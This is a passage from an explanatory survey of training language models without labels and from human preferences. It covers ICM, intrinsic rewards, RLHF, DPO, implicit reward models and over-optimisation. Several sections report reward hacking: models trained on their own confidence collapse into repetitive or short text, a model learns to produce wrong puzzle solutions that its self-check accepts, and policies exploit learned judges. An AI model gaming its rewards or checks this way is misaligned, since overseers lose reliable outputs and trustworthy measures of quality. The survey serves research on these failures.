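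The theorem also doesn't quite cover training without labels, because the penalty divides by N. Qiu and colleagues offer a conjecture about when the same result should hold in that case. Their experiments are preliminary and don't compare the penalty with others.

### When another concept stands out more

Without labels, a model can only judge by criteria it would apply on its own. To show this, Wen and colleagues built pairs of poems in which the one that mentioned the sun always counted as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. As expected, ICM did no better than chance, because nothing in the poems or the question revealed this preference.

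A harder case arises when the question is clear but another pattern in the data is more prominent than the answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built tests of this kind in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Their methods included bootstrapping and several classifiers that learn from a model's activations, but not ICM, which earlier work had found about as accurate as bootstrapping. One of the classifiers, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in the activations along which a claim and its opposite get confident, opposite scores.

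In one test, the model had to pick the correct one of two mathematical solutions after reading that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and changing the solution's tense by less than 2.

The result was starker for political comments from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, which were labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. The two labels were uncorrelated, but when the prompt asked about factual accuracy, nearly every method still gave answers that matched political leaning better than accuracy. The only exceptions were classifiers that combined many directions in the activations.

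Most real collections also contain far more examples of one kind than the other. Canavan and colleagues tested ways to separate safe computer commands from malicious ones when 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe. No method that learned from those examples had an AUROC above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. One classifier that learned instead from labels on a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, reached 0.87, but only with the 70-billion-parameter model.

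The methods were also poor at recognising questions with no correct answer. When Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematical solutions with statements of liberal or conservative values, every method assigned roughly equal confidence to both. The mixture was artificial, as they acknowledge, and some methods' confidence depended partly on which collection an example came from.

Such failures are especially dangerous because they can go undetected. People most want label-free methods for questions they can't check themselves, such as whether an AI system has broken the law in a way nobody would notice. On those questions, a classifier that had learned to detect political leaning or agreement with the user might still look coherent.

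### Rewards from confidence and agreement

ICM first chooses labels and then trains the model on them. Other methods skip the labels and use reinforcement learning to raise an intrinsic reward, computed from the model's own confidence or from agreement among its answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these methods. For an answer of n tokens, let p be the model's next-token probabilities at each position, H their entropy, and U the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

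| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | (1/n) Σ KL(U ‖ p) |
| Token entropy | −(1/n) Σ H(p) |
| Log-likelihood per token | (1/n) Σ log p(chosen token) |
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common among N samples, otherwise 0 |

Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the model gives each 50%, self-certainty is 0 and the entropy reward is −0.69. If it gives one of them 90%, self-certainty rises to 0.51 and the entropy reward to −0.33. The rewards are the same whichever token has the 90%, so they can favour correct answers only if the model is already more confident in those answers.

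Majority voting also depends on each sample being more likely right than wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model generates five independent samples, each with a 60% chance of being right. The majority is then right 68% of the time (34.6% for exactly three right answers, 25.9% for four and 7.8% for five), so voting improves on a single answer. If each sample has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right 32% of the time, which is worse than a single answer.

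(With more than two possible answers, an answer that is right 40% of the time can still win if the wrong samples are split among several alternatives.)

Whether voting helps overall depends on how often the model's most common answer is right. If it is right on half the questions, voting leaves accuracy at 50%. But Nakkiran and colleagues found that many base models are well calibrated on short answers, so when 60% of the samples agree, their answer is right about 60% of the time. If there are two possible answers, a single sample is then right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, and a majority vote of five is right about 54% of the time. More votes can raise accuracy only to about 60%, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

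### Sharpening

Training on majority votes pushes a model towards always giving its favourite answer. He and colleagues analyse a common form of reinforcement learning that maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the model's previous version. If p is the probability of the majority answer, the best update changes it to:

p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

When β is 1, each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e, or about 2.7. An answer that starts at 60% rises to 80% after one update and 99.6% after five. If that answer is wrong, the correct one falls from 40% to 20% and then to less than 0.5%.

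The sharpening theorem by He and colleagues describes where this process ends. If the majority answer never changes and every step makes it more probable, the model eventually gives that answer every time. The different ways of reaching it keep their relative probabilities. Real training is slower and less regular than in the formula, because each step makes a smaller change and a small sample sometimes produces the wrong majority answer. The researchers extend the analysis to the confidence rewards, which also strengthen whatever the model already prefers.

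A separate experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on one problem at a time, for 25 problems, with log-likelihood per token as the reward. The model's most probable answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training just made the model more confident in its initial answer.

### Rise and collapse

On a larger set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, training on majority votes at first worked about as well as training on the correct answers. Later, the model's answers agreed with each other more and more while accuracy fell. He et al. tried many settings and five kinds of reward, and nearly every combination eventually made the model worse. Even the most stable setup collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

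The rewards failed in different ways. With self-certainty and majority voting, performance declined slowly. Rewarding an answer's total probability, which favours short texts, made answers shorter. Rewards that averaged entropy or log-likelihood over the tokens led to repetition, similar to the loops Zhang and colleagues found among GPT-2's most probable texts. These are examples of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

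The theorem alone doesn't explain the collapse. If the majority answers stayed fixed, accuracy would level off at the share of problems on which the initial majority answer was right. In some of the experiments, the share of rewards that agreed with the correct answers fell almost to zero, so the majority answers must have changed. One plausible reason is that the model uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update that makes its answers to one problem more uniform can make its answers to others worse.

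Results with smaller training sets fit this explanation. Training stayed stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Training on 32 problems also moved the model about half as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, as training on 512. For this reason, He and colleagues recommend intrinsic rewards for test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on the questions it has to answer. Training on the 40 problems from the AMC 2023 mathematics competition raised accuracy on those problems and on a different competition.

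One result makes it doubtful that these gains come from the model's judgement. The researchers picked 32 problems on which the majority answer was nearly always wrong, trained the model on those votes, and still saw accuracy rise on other problems. Rewarding wrong answers can't have taught the model mathematics, but it may have taught it to finish its solutions and present the answer in the required format. Most of the experiments also used Qwen models. Wen and colleagues point to earlier work in which even random rewards raised Qwen's benchmark scores but not Llama's, and they attribute Qwen's gains to leaked test data.

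The time to collapse may still be a useful measure of a base model. Across seven models, those that lasted longer under majority-vote training tended to gain more from ordinary training with correct answers. Detecting collapse requires the correct answers, because He and colleagues define it as the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match those that correct answers would give. They nonetheless say that the test needs no correct answers.

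### Checking an answer as a separate task

Asking a model to check its answer can give a better reward than measuring its confidence while it writes. He et al. tested this on Countdown puzzles, in which a player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Finding a combination that works is hard, but checking one takes only a short calculation. The model wrote a solution, then answered a second prompt asking whether the solution was correct, and its answer was used as the reward.

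Training base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on their own verdicts worked much better than training them on log-likelihood per token. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model found incorrect solutions that its own check accepted. Accuracy then recovered, and the share of puzzles the model solved correctly kept rising. Even so, the accuracy of the verdicts settled only somewhere above 50%.

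The wording of the check mattered a great deal. The smaller base model improved with only one of two checking prompts, while an instruction-tuned version improved with both, from just over 60% to more than 80%.

He et al. classify self-verification as an external reward, alongside software tests and proof checkers. The arithmetic is external because it has a definite answer whatever the model believes. The checker is less so, because the model is checking its own solutions and can repeat the mistakes it made in writing them. The advantage comes from using a puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, so it is weak evidence that self-verification would help with essays or advice.

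### Do a model's scores already contain a reward?

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that every language model trained to predict text already contains a general reward model, which can be recovered from the language model's next-token scores alone. Their argument draws on inverse reinforcement learning, which Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) had already connected to next-token training in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

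Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an expert's behaviour and works out what reward the expert might have been pursuing. In the version Li and colleagues use, the expert is the writer, each token is an action, and each context s is the text so far. Let f(s, a) be the model's score for token a, and V(s) the logarithm of the softmax total:

V(s) = ln Σ exp f(s, a), so ln p(a | s) = f(s, a) − V(s)

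The theory treats f(s, a) as the value of choosing a now and continuing well, and V(s) as the value of being in context s. The immediate reward for a token is then the value of choosing it minus the value of the context s′ that it leads to:

r(s, a) = f(s, a) − V(s′) = ln p(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

This works because maximising log-likelihood is also the objective for finding f in this form of inverse reinforcement learning. The mathematics is sound, but adding up the rewards over a whole answer shows how little is new. Each V(s′) cancels against the V(s) of the next token, and what remains is:

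total reward = log-likelihood of the answer + V(prompt)

The last term is the same for any two answers to the same prompt, so the reward ranks them exactly by log-likelihood. In Zhang and colleagues' phone-menu example, the repetition would score 63 points higher than the reasonable continuation.

Li and colleagues prove that the reward's preferences will be close to the true ones if the writers in the corpus behaved almost optimally according to the true reward. A later survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), also lists near-optimal writing as an assumption. This may be reasonable for a careful collection of good answers, but for the web it would mean that even careless and mistaken writers were close to optimal.

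The guarantee is also weak for long texts. The error in the preference probabilities is at most (H/2)·ε, where H is the number of tokens and ε is the largest gap between the writers' and the model's log-probabilities for any token. With 100 tokens and a gap of 0.1, the limit is 5, which guarantees nothing because an error in probability can't exceed 1.

The rewards for single tokens aren't unique. Adding 5 to every score in one context leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it raises the reward of the token chosen there by 5 and lowers the reward of the token before it by 5. Li and colleagues accept that different rewards can explain the same behaviour, so they claim only that comparisons between answers are accurate. *LC-ERD* (2026) claims to remove the ambiguity by taking the smallest reward that fits the data, but this is a convention and gives no evidence that writers were pursuing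 that reward.

Li and colleagues report that their method beat LLM judges in experiments and could beat reward models trained on human preferences. Their formula may do better than the phone-menu example suggests because it also covers asking the model whether an answer is correct and scoring the answer by the probability of "Yes", which is close to P(True). But this generality weakens the theory as an explanation, because it justifies scoring an answer by its log-likelihood just as much as asking the model whether the answer is correct. On TruthfulQA, Ren and colleagues found that asking worked far better.

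*Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) identifies a related problem in open-ended writing. A reward equal to a token's log-probability is highest for the most predictable token, so training on it favours trivial text. The proposed correction compares a general model with a specialist trained on good writing of the relevant kind, which someone has to choose, and adjusts the result according to each token's probability.

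Rewards based on a model's probabilities also seem to generalise poorly even when they are trained on human preferences. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* compares them with ordinary reward models, which compute a score from the model's activations. With the same data and starting model, the probability-based rewards did worse on unfamiliar material because they relied more on superficial features of individual tokens. This is consistent with Kauf and colleagues' finding that probability changes a great deal between near-synonymous sentences.

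### What people still decide

People still make important choices in all these methods. In ICM, a person writes the question. The goal for the Claude assistant was to be "helpful, harmless, and honest", and the base model used what it had learned from its corpus to interpret those words. Wen and colleagues expect people to keep writing such principles and checking that models interpret them as intended.

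A person also has to write the consistency rule. On Alpaca, removing it nearly always led the search to give every claim the same label. On TruthfulQA, the rule brought in information from the answer key. Even a good rule may not determine which of two opposite labellings is correct. Contrast-consistent search, for example, finds a direction that separates true claims from false ones but doesn't show which end is true. Wen and colleagues and Canavan and colleagues both settled this in their tests by choosing the labelling that scored better against the correct labels.

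The earlier choice of corpus probably matters most. It determines which concepts the model has, which stand out, and which misconceptions look coherent. Any large corpus already includes corrections and marked homework, so training "without labels" means training without new labels.

Finally, knowing when to stop requires correct answers to at least some questions, because accuracy can peak and then fall. This happened both in training on intrinsic rewards and in Shrivastava and colleagues' attempts to reproduce ICM.

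## How are human preferences turned into a training signal?

To turn human preferences into a training signal, developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two outputs people would choose. For example, a labeller can read "The cup fell and sang" next to "The cup fell and broke" and choose the second. Developers then train the language model to write outputs that the reward model scores highly. Unlike base training, this procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), grades text that the language model has written.

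### From comparisons to scores

RLHF usually starts from a model already trained on demonstrations. The model writes several outputs for the same prompt, and a labeller picks the best one or ranks them all. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that people in early trials struggled to give consistent, fine-grained grades to single outputs. In the paper's artificial tests, comparisons were almost as useful for training as exact grades.

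The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with a new last layer. Instead of a score for every token in the vocabulary, this layer computes a single number, r, from the activations at the end of the output. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects these numbers to people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If output A scores 1.2 and output B scores 0.8, the formula gives 3.32 / (3.32 + 2.23), so it predicts that people will prefer A 60% of the time.

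Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the labeller's actual choice. Here the formula gives A a probability of 0.6, so the loss is 0.51 if the labeller picks A and 0.92 if the labeller picks B. Picking A raises the gap between the two rewards in proportion to 0.4, and picking B lowers it in proportion to 0.6. If 60% of labellers pick A, these changes cancel out, as they can in base training. The gap therefore reflects how often people prefer one output to the other.

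The predictions depend only on the gap between two scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves them unchanged. Developers therefore fix the zero point by convention. For InstructGPT, OpenAI shifted the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero.

The formula also assumes that a single scale can describe everyone's preferences. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, it must predict that they prefer A to C 69% of the time. A real group's preferences may not fit such a scale. Suppose a third of labellers rank three outputs A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds of them then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The reward model fits these preferences best by giving all three outputs the same score. A 60% preference also doesn't show whether every labeller was nearly indifferent or the group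 was sharply divided.

### Training against the reward model

In the last stage, the language model writes answers to new prompts and the reward model scores them, so no labeller has to read them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more probable. The early experiments used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much the model can change in one update. The reward model scores only finished answers, so the algorithm has to estimate how much each token contributed to the score.

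Developers subtract a penalty from the score. If p is the model at the start of this stage and π is the model in training, the full reward for an answer y is:

r(y) − β ln[π(y) / p(y)]

The penalty, averaged over the model's answers, is β times the KL divergence from the starting model. It prevents the model from settling on one high-scoring answer to each prompt. It also keeps the model's answers close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, since scores become unreliable further from that text.

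Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty for another purpose in their experiments. They asked labellers to judge only the style of a continuation and relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic, so much of the standard for coherence and relevance came from the starting model's own probabilities.

### The ideal result

If training worked perfectly, it would produce this distribution:

π*(y) = p(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

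Z is the total of p(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all possible outputs, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model can write only two continuations, a bland one with probability 0.9 and reward 0, and a good one with probability 0.1 and reward 1. At β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the good one's probability by e², or 7.39, and leaves the bland one's at 0.9. Z is then 0.9 + 0.739 = 1.639, so the good one's new probability is 0.739 / 1.639, or 45%. At β = 0.25, the multiplier is e⁴, or 54.6.

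| Continuation | Reward | Before training | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bland | 0 | 90% | 55% | 14% |
| Good | 1 | 10% | 45% | 86% |

This is the best result because the average reward minus the penalty equals β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence from π to π*. β ln Z is fixed, and the divergence is smallest when π equals π*. In the example with β = 0.5, leaving the model unchanged gives a total of 0.10. Always writing the good continuation gives −0.15, because the penalty exceeds the reward. Writing it 45% of the time gives 0.25.

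The formula reweights what the starting model can already write. If the good continuation had started at one in a million, the same reward at β = 0.25 would have raised it only to about 55 in a million. Training on demonstrations first can therefore matter a great deal, because it makes some good answers probable enough that the reward can make them common.

Actual training only approximates this. The model learns from the answers it samples, and what it learns carries over to other answers through its parameters. Ziegler and colleagues compared their trained models with an estimate of the ideal result for a reward they knew exactly. After two million practice continuations, the models still fell significantly short of that estimate, but further training largely closed the gap.

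### The founding experiments

OpenAI developed this method for language models in three studies between 2019 and 2022. In the first, Ziegler and colleagues used the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to write 24-token continuations of excerpts from books. Labellers picked the most "positive and happy" of four continuations or, in a separate task, the most "vividly descriptive". The researchers trained the reward model on 5,000 such choices.

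In one excerpt, three characters go to the counter of a police station. Before training, the model continued with lines such as "Hello, can I help you?" After training, it wrote that the constable "smiled as he saw them, obviously pleased to see them". On 1,024 new excerpts, labellers preferred the trained model's continuations 88% of the time for positive feeling and 86% for description.

The same study trained models to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, using 60,000 choices, but the labels rewarded copying, which the researchers hadn't intended. In the trained models' summaries, 98% of sentences for news articles and 71% for Reddit posts were copied whole from the source. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones people had written 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. The labellers' instructions were to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and a copied sentence is quick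 to check. Copying did make the summaries accurate. The researchers judged 29 of 30 news summaries accurate, compared with 6 of 30 before training.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, responded by working much more closely with their labellers. They defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveys a Reddit post to someone who can't read it, trained labellers on that standard and checked their work. Labellers then agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

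"Learning to summarize from human feedback" (2020) describes a study that collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Readers preferred summaries by a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained using these comparisons to the original posters' summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had trained only on people's summaries, the figure was 43%. The models trained using comparisons also wrote longer summaries, and adjusting for length lowered their scores by about five percentage points. The study had no control group trained on an equally expensive set of high-quality demonstrations, so it can't show that comparisons are a better use of labellers' time.

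The reward model was sensitive to meaning as well as wording. When the researchers swapped the people's roles in a summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model gave the original the higher score 97% of the time. Small base models had scored only 71 to 82% on role-swapped sentences when judged by the probabilities they assigned, although the reward model had the advantage of seeing the post being summarised. However, the reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When a human edit improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model gave the edited version the higher score only 63% of the time, whereas people preferred it 76% of the time.

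*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how OpenAI then applied the method to its customers' general requests. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and this stage used around 13,000 prompts. Labellers then ranked between four and nine outputs for each of another 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine outputs yields 36 pairs, but these overlap so much that the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled them as if they were independent. The team solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. Reinforcement learning used 31,000 unlabelled prompts.

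Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its outputs, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT's training initially lowered scores on several standard tests, including HellaSwag, but mixing some ordinary next-token training back in greatly reduced these drops.

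These models learned the preferences of a small group of labellers, but other labellers largely shared those preferences. Labellers who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had. Reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on 72% of the time, and those of other labellers 70%. Labellers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so the reward models could not have done much better.

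### Later practice

Developers have since replaced all these models, and a reward model trained on human comparisons is now one of several sources of feedback. For mathematics and code, automatic checks can replace the reward model, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1. A language model can also make the comparisons by applying a rubric written by people. According to *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, developers also use reward models to choose the best of several outputs, to filter training data and to label pairs for training methods that don't use reinforcement learning.

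### Direct preference optimization

The best known of those methods is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from the reweighting formula. The formula gives the ideal model for any reward. Rearranged, it gives the reward for which any model would be ideal:

r(y) = β ln[π(y) / p(y)] + β ln Z

Z is hard to compute because it covers every possible output, but it is the same for any two answers to one prompt. When this expression replaces the rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula, Z cancels:

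P(A preferred to B) = σ(β ln[π(A)/p(A)] − β ln[π(B)/p(B)])

Here σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The right-hand side contains only probabilities from the language model and its starting version, so developers can fit the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model or new samples during training.

Suppose 73% of labellers prefer the good continuation to the bland one in the earlier example, with β = 0.5. Before training, π equals p, so the formula predicts that 50% will prefer it. Training raises the good continuation's probability and lowers the bland one's until the prediction reaches 73%. The good continuation then has a probability of 45%, the same result as before, because a reward gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% preference. If every labeller preferred the good one, no finite gap would fit the data, and the loss would keep falling as the bland continuation's probability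 approached zero, whatever the value of β.

Each update is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly. A version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

When Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge summaries of Reddit posts, it preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57% of the time. Human judges who compared the two methods directly chose DPO 58% of the time. The models had at most six billion parameters. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) names simplicity and more stable training as DPO's main advantages over RLHF, but later researchers have disputed whether DPO performs as well as RLHF.

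### Implicit reward models and paraphrase

After DPO training, the implicit reward β ln[π(y)/p(y)] can serve as a score for any answer y. It measures how far preference training has raised the answer's probability. It is a better candidate for a judge than raw log-likelihood because the effects of length and word frequency cancel to the extent that the model before and after training shares them.

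Even so, an implicit reward model often judges worse than an explicit one trained on the same comparisons. One proposed explanation is that the implicit model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them, and writing is often harder. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* rules this out using the task of finding a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. An implicit reward model told correct routes from incorrect ones 99% of the time, slightly better than an explicit one, but never wrote a correct route itself.

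The reweighting formula explains how this is possible. For an answer to score one point higher than its rival at β = 0.25, the ratio of its probability to its rival's only has to rise 55-fold. If the answer started at one in a billion, the model will still almost never write it. A language model's probabilities can therefore contain an accurate judgement that doesn't improve its writing.

The researchers attribute the weakness to wording instead. They trained both kinds of reward model to favour answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed, using four fixed wordings of each. Both kinds were perfect on those wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit models were right only 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

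The softmax can produce such a reversal. When a training step raises the probability of "broke" after "The cup fell and", it lowers the probability of the near-synonym "shattered". Similarly, where an answer already agrees with the statement, training makes the particular words of the preferred answers more likely and other ways of agreeing less likely. Where an answer disagrees, training makes the words of the rejected answers less likely, which makes other ways of disagreeing more likely. An explicit reward model generalizes to new wordings because answers with similar meanings tend to have similar activations.

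With realistic data the results were less one-sided. The table shows average accuracy for six models with one to eight billion parameters.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75% | 65% |
| General chat | The same chat, paraphrased or translated | 67% | 60% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62% | 72% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97% | 97% |
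| Mathematics | Mathematics from another collection | 99% | 52% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 51% | 52% |

Implicit reward models did worse than explicit ones when the subject stayed the same and the wording changed, but better when they moved from chat to mathematics and code. The researchers don't explain that advantage, and it makes their title too broad. They also tested reward models that are asked whether a response is good and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. These behaved like the explicit ones.

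### The trade-off between reward and probability

The reweighting formula also predicts how reward relates to probability in the text that a trained model writes. Taking logarithms gives:

ln π*(y) = ln p(y) + r(y)/β − ln Z

The average of the left-hand side is nearly constant across large batches of outputs sampled from π*, in the same way that nearly all long runs of coin flips contain about the expected amount of information. Since ln Z is fixed, the sum of the average of ln p(y) and the average of r(y)/β is also nearly constant. A batch with a higher average reward therefore has a lower average log-probability under the starting model.

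Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) proved this in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* and extended it to models trained with DPO. In the example with two continuations and β = 0.5, a batch of 1,000 outputs might contain 400 good ones, which gives an average reward of 0.4 and an average ln p(y) of −0.98. Another batch might contain 500 good ones, which gives averages of 0.5 and −1.20.

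They also tested a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with RLHF. They sampled answers to 1,000 prompts with various sampling methods and temperatures, then resampled these answers into 50,000 large batches. The correlation between a batch's average reward and its average log-probability under the earlier model was −0.93. For single answers, however, more probable answers tended to have higher rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.38. This kind of reversal between individuals and groups is called Simpson's paradox.

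The experiment supports the theorem less directly than the figure of −0.93 suggests. The theorem covers batches sampled from one fixed distribution, and large batches of that kind hardly differ from one another. To get a wide range of averages, the experiment varied the sampling method and temperature, which changes the distribution. It also measured quality by the reward model's score, since no people rated the answers.

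The trade-off helps explain why a base model's probabilities become a worse guide after preference training. The trained model rarely produces an answer that was improbable under the starting model unless that answer has a high reward, so the improbable answers that do appear tend to be better than improbable answers in general. Stiennon and colleagues saw this effect when they used log-probabilities from models without feedback training to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. On summaries from models trained with feedback, log-probability was right 50% of the time or less, while the reward model was right 62% of the time. Using larger models without feedback training didn't reliably improve the predictions. This doesn't conflict with the positive correlation that Tan and colleagues found, because they pooled answers to many prompts, while Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries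 of the same post.

### Do preferences teach a standard or select one?

The reweighting formula shows that preference training mostly selects among things the model can already write. It doesn't show where the standard for selecting them comes from, because the reward could follow any standard, including one the model had never encountered. The number of comparisons a reward model needs is better evidence of where the standard comes from.

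Ziegler and colleagues found no clear benefit from training on more than 5,000 human choices in the two style tasks. When labellers compared models trained on 5,000 and 20,000 choices, they preferred the 5,000-choice model 48% of the time for positive feeling and 47% for description. A choice among four options carries at most two bits of information, so 5,000 choices carry at most 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes, about the size of 200 words of plain text. Disagreement among labellers reduces this further. It would be very hard to define vivid description in 200 words for a reader who didn't already know English.

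A crude list of cheerful adjectives would fit in 200 words and might please labellers, but only if it worked in context. Labellers compared the model trained on their own 5,000 choices with one trained on the scores of a classifier, which had learned to recognise positive language from a large set of Amazon reviews. They preferred the model trained on their choices 77% of the time, so their choices evidently taught the model a kind of cheerfulness suited to fiction rather than to product reviews.

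Summarising needed more data, which suggests that the standard for a good summary was harder to identify or that the models had learned it less well. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons and found that each doubling of the data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, while each doubling of model size added about 1.8. Over the full ranges they tested, that comes to about 3 points for eight times as many labels and about 11 for a model 80 times larger. Much of a reward model's ability therefore seems to come from the language model it was trained from, although a larger model may also learn more from each label.

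InstructGPT's behaviour outside its fine-tuning data also suggests that a model can learn much of what makes an answer good before it is trained on human labels. More than 96% of that data was in English and very little of it involved code, yet the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages and could answer questions about code. The labels could teach it to treat a request as something to carry out, but they can't have taught it what a good answer in another language looks like. It had already learned the other language in base training. The Claude assistant that researchers trained without human preference labels is further evidence that models can learn much of this beforehand.

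Rafailov and colleagues describe preference training as selecting among behaviors a model has already learned. A coding assistant should recognize common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but it should write like the best programmers in its training data, even if they are rare. Similarly, a model should be able to identify a misconception that half of people believe, but it should not present it as true in half its answers on the subject.

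Preferences can also teach a standard that the model would never have applied by itself. Base models had no basis for choosing the poem that mentioned the sun as the better of two, but labelled comparisons could easily have taught them this rule. The copied summaries are an intermediate case. GPT-2 already copied some of the time, and although nobody asked for more copying, the labels favoured it because it was the easiest way to write something the labellers would accept as accurate.

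## What goes wrong when a model is trained to please a learned judge?

A model trained to please a learned judge usually improves at first and then gets worse, because training finds outputs that the judge scores too highly. Researchers call this over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking. Even if the judge predicted people's choices perfectly, the model would learn to write answers that are long, agreeable or convincing rather than right, because people sometimes prefer them.

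### Where a reward model's scores can be trusted

A reward model learns from comparisons between a language model's outputs, so the data determine its scores only for similar outputs. Suppose the answers in the comparisons had 50 to 200 words, and labellers usually preferred the longer ones because they contained more information. A reward model could fit these choices by adding one point for every 100 words. A rambling 1,000-word answer would then get eight more points for length than a good 200-word answer, although no labeller ever saw an answer that long. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute such wrong scores to the network having to generalise from very little feedback.

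Searching directly for high-scoring answers shows how badly a reward model can extrapolate. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used a program that repeatedly swaps tokens in an answer to raise its score. For the question "What is the best thing ever?", a reward model with two billion parameters gave 9.7 to a string ending "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" A labeller would be very unlikely to prefer that string to "LOVE", the model's highest-scoring one-word answer to a similar question, which scored only 4.6.

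The KL penalty stops reinforcement learning from searching this freely, but training still moves the language model away from the outputs that labellers compared.

### The rise and fall of true quality

Measuring true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced people with a "gold" judge, a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work, and defined true quality as its score. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

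The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence between the kept answers and ordinary ones is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score over a single answer closely followed this curve:

R = d(α − βd)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β how fast the proxy's errors eat into the gain. (This β is a fitted coefficient and has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty.) With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the curve gives these values:

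| Samples, n | KL divergence | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 2.05 | 1.43 | 0.41 |
| 60 | 3.11 | 1.76 | 0.21 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | −0.52 |

Quality peaks at d = α/2β, which is 1 here and corresponds to just over six samples. By about 147 samples the gain is gone, and with 1,000 the chosen answer is worse on average than one picked at random. This example uses round numbers for the coefficients. In the experiments, larger proxies had a smaller β, so their scores stayed useful for longer. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 samples, then tested it successfully with 60,000.

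Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, best fit by the curve d(α − β ln d). It used much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same quality, so KL divergence isn't a comparable measure of optimisation across the two methods.

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores two points above average is then, on average, one point above average in true quality. The other point is noise, but choosing a higher-scoring answer still tends to give a better one. For quality to fall, the proxy's errors must grow faster than its scores, as in the example of the 1,000-word answer. Gao and colleagues think that errors outside the training data are mainly responsible.

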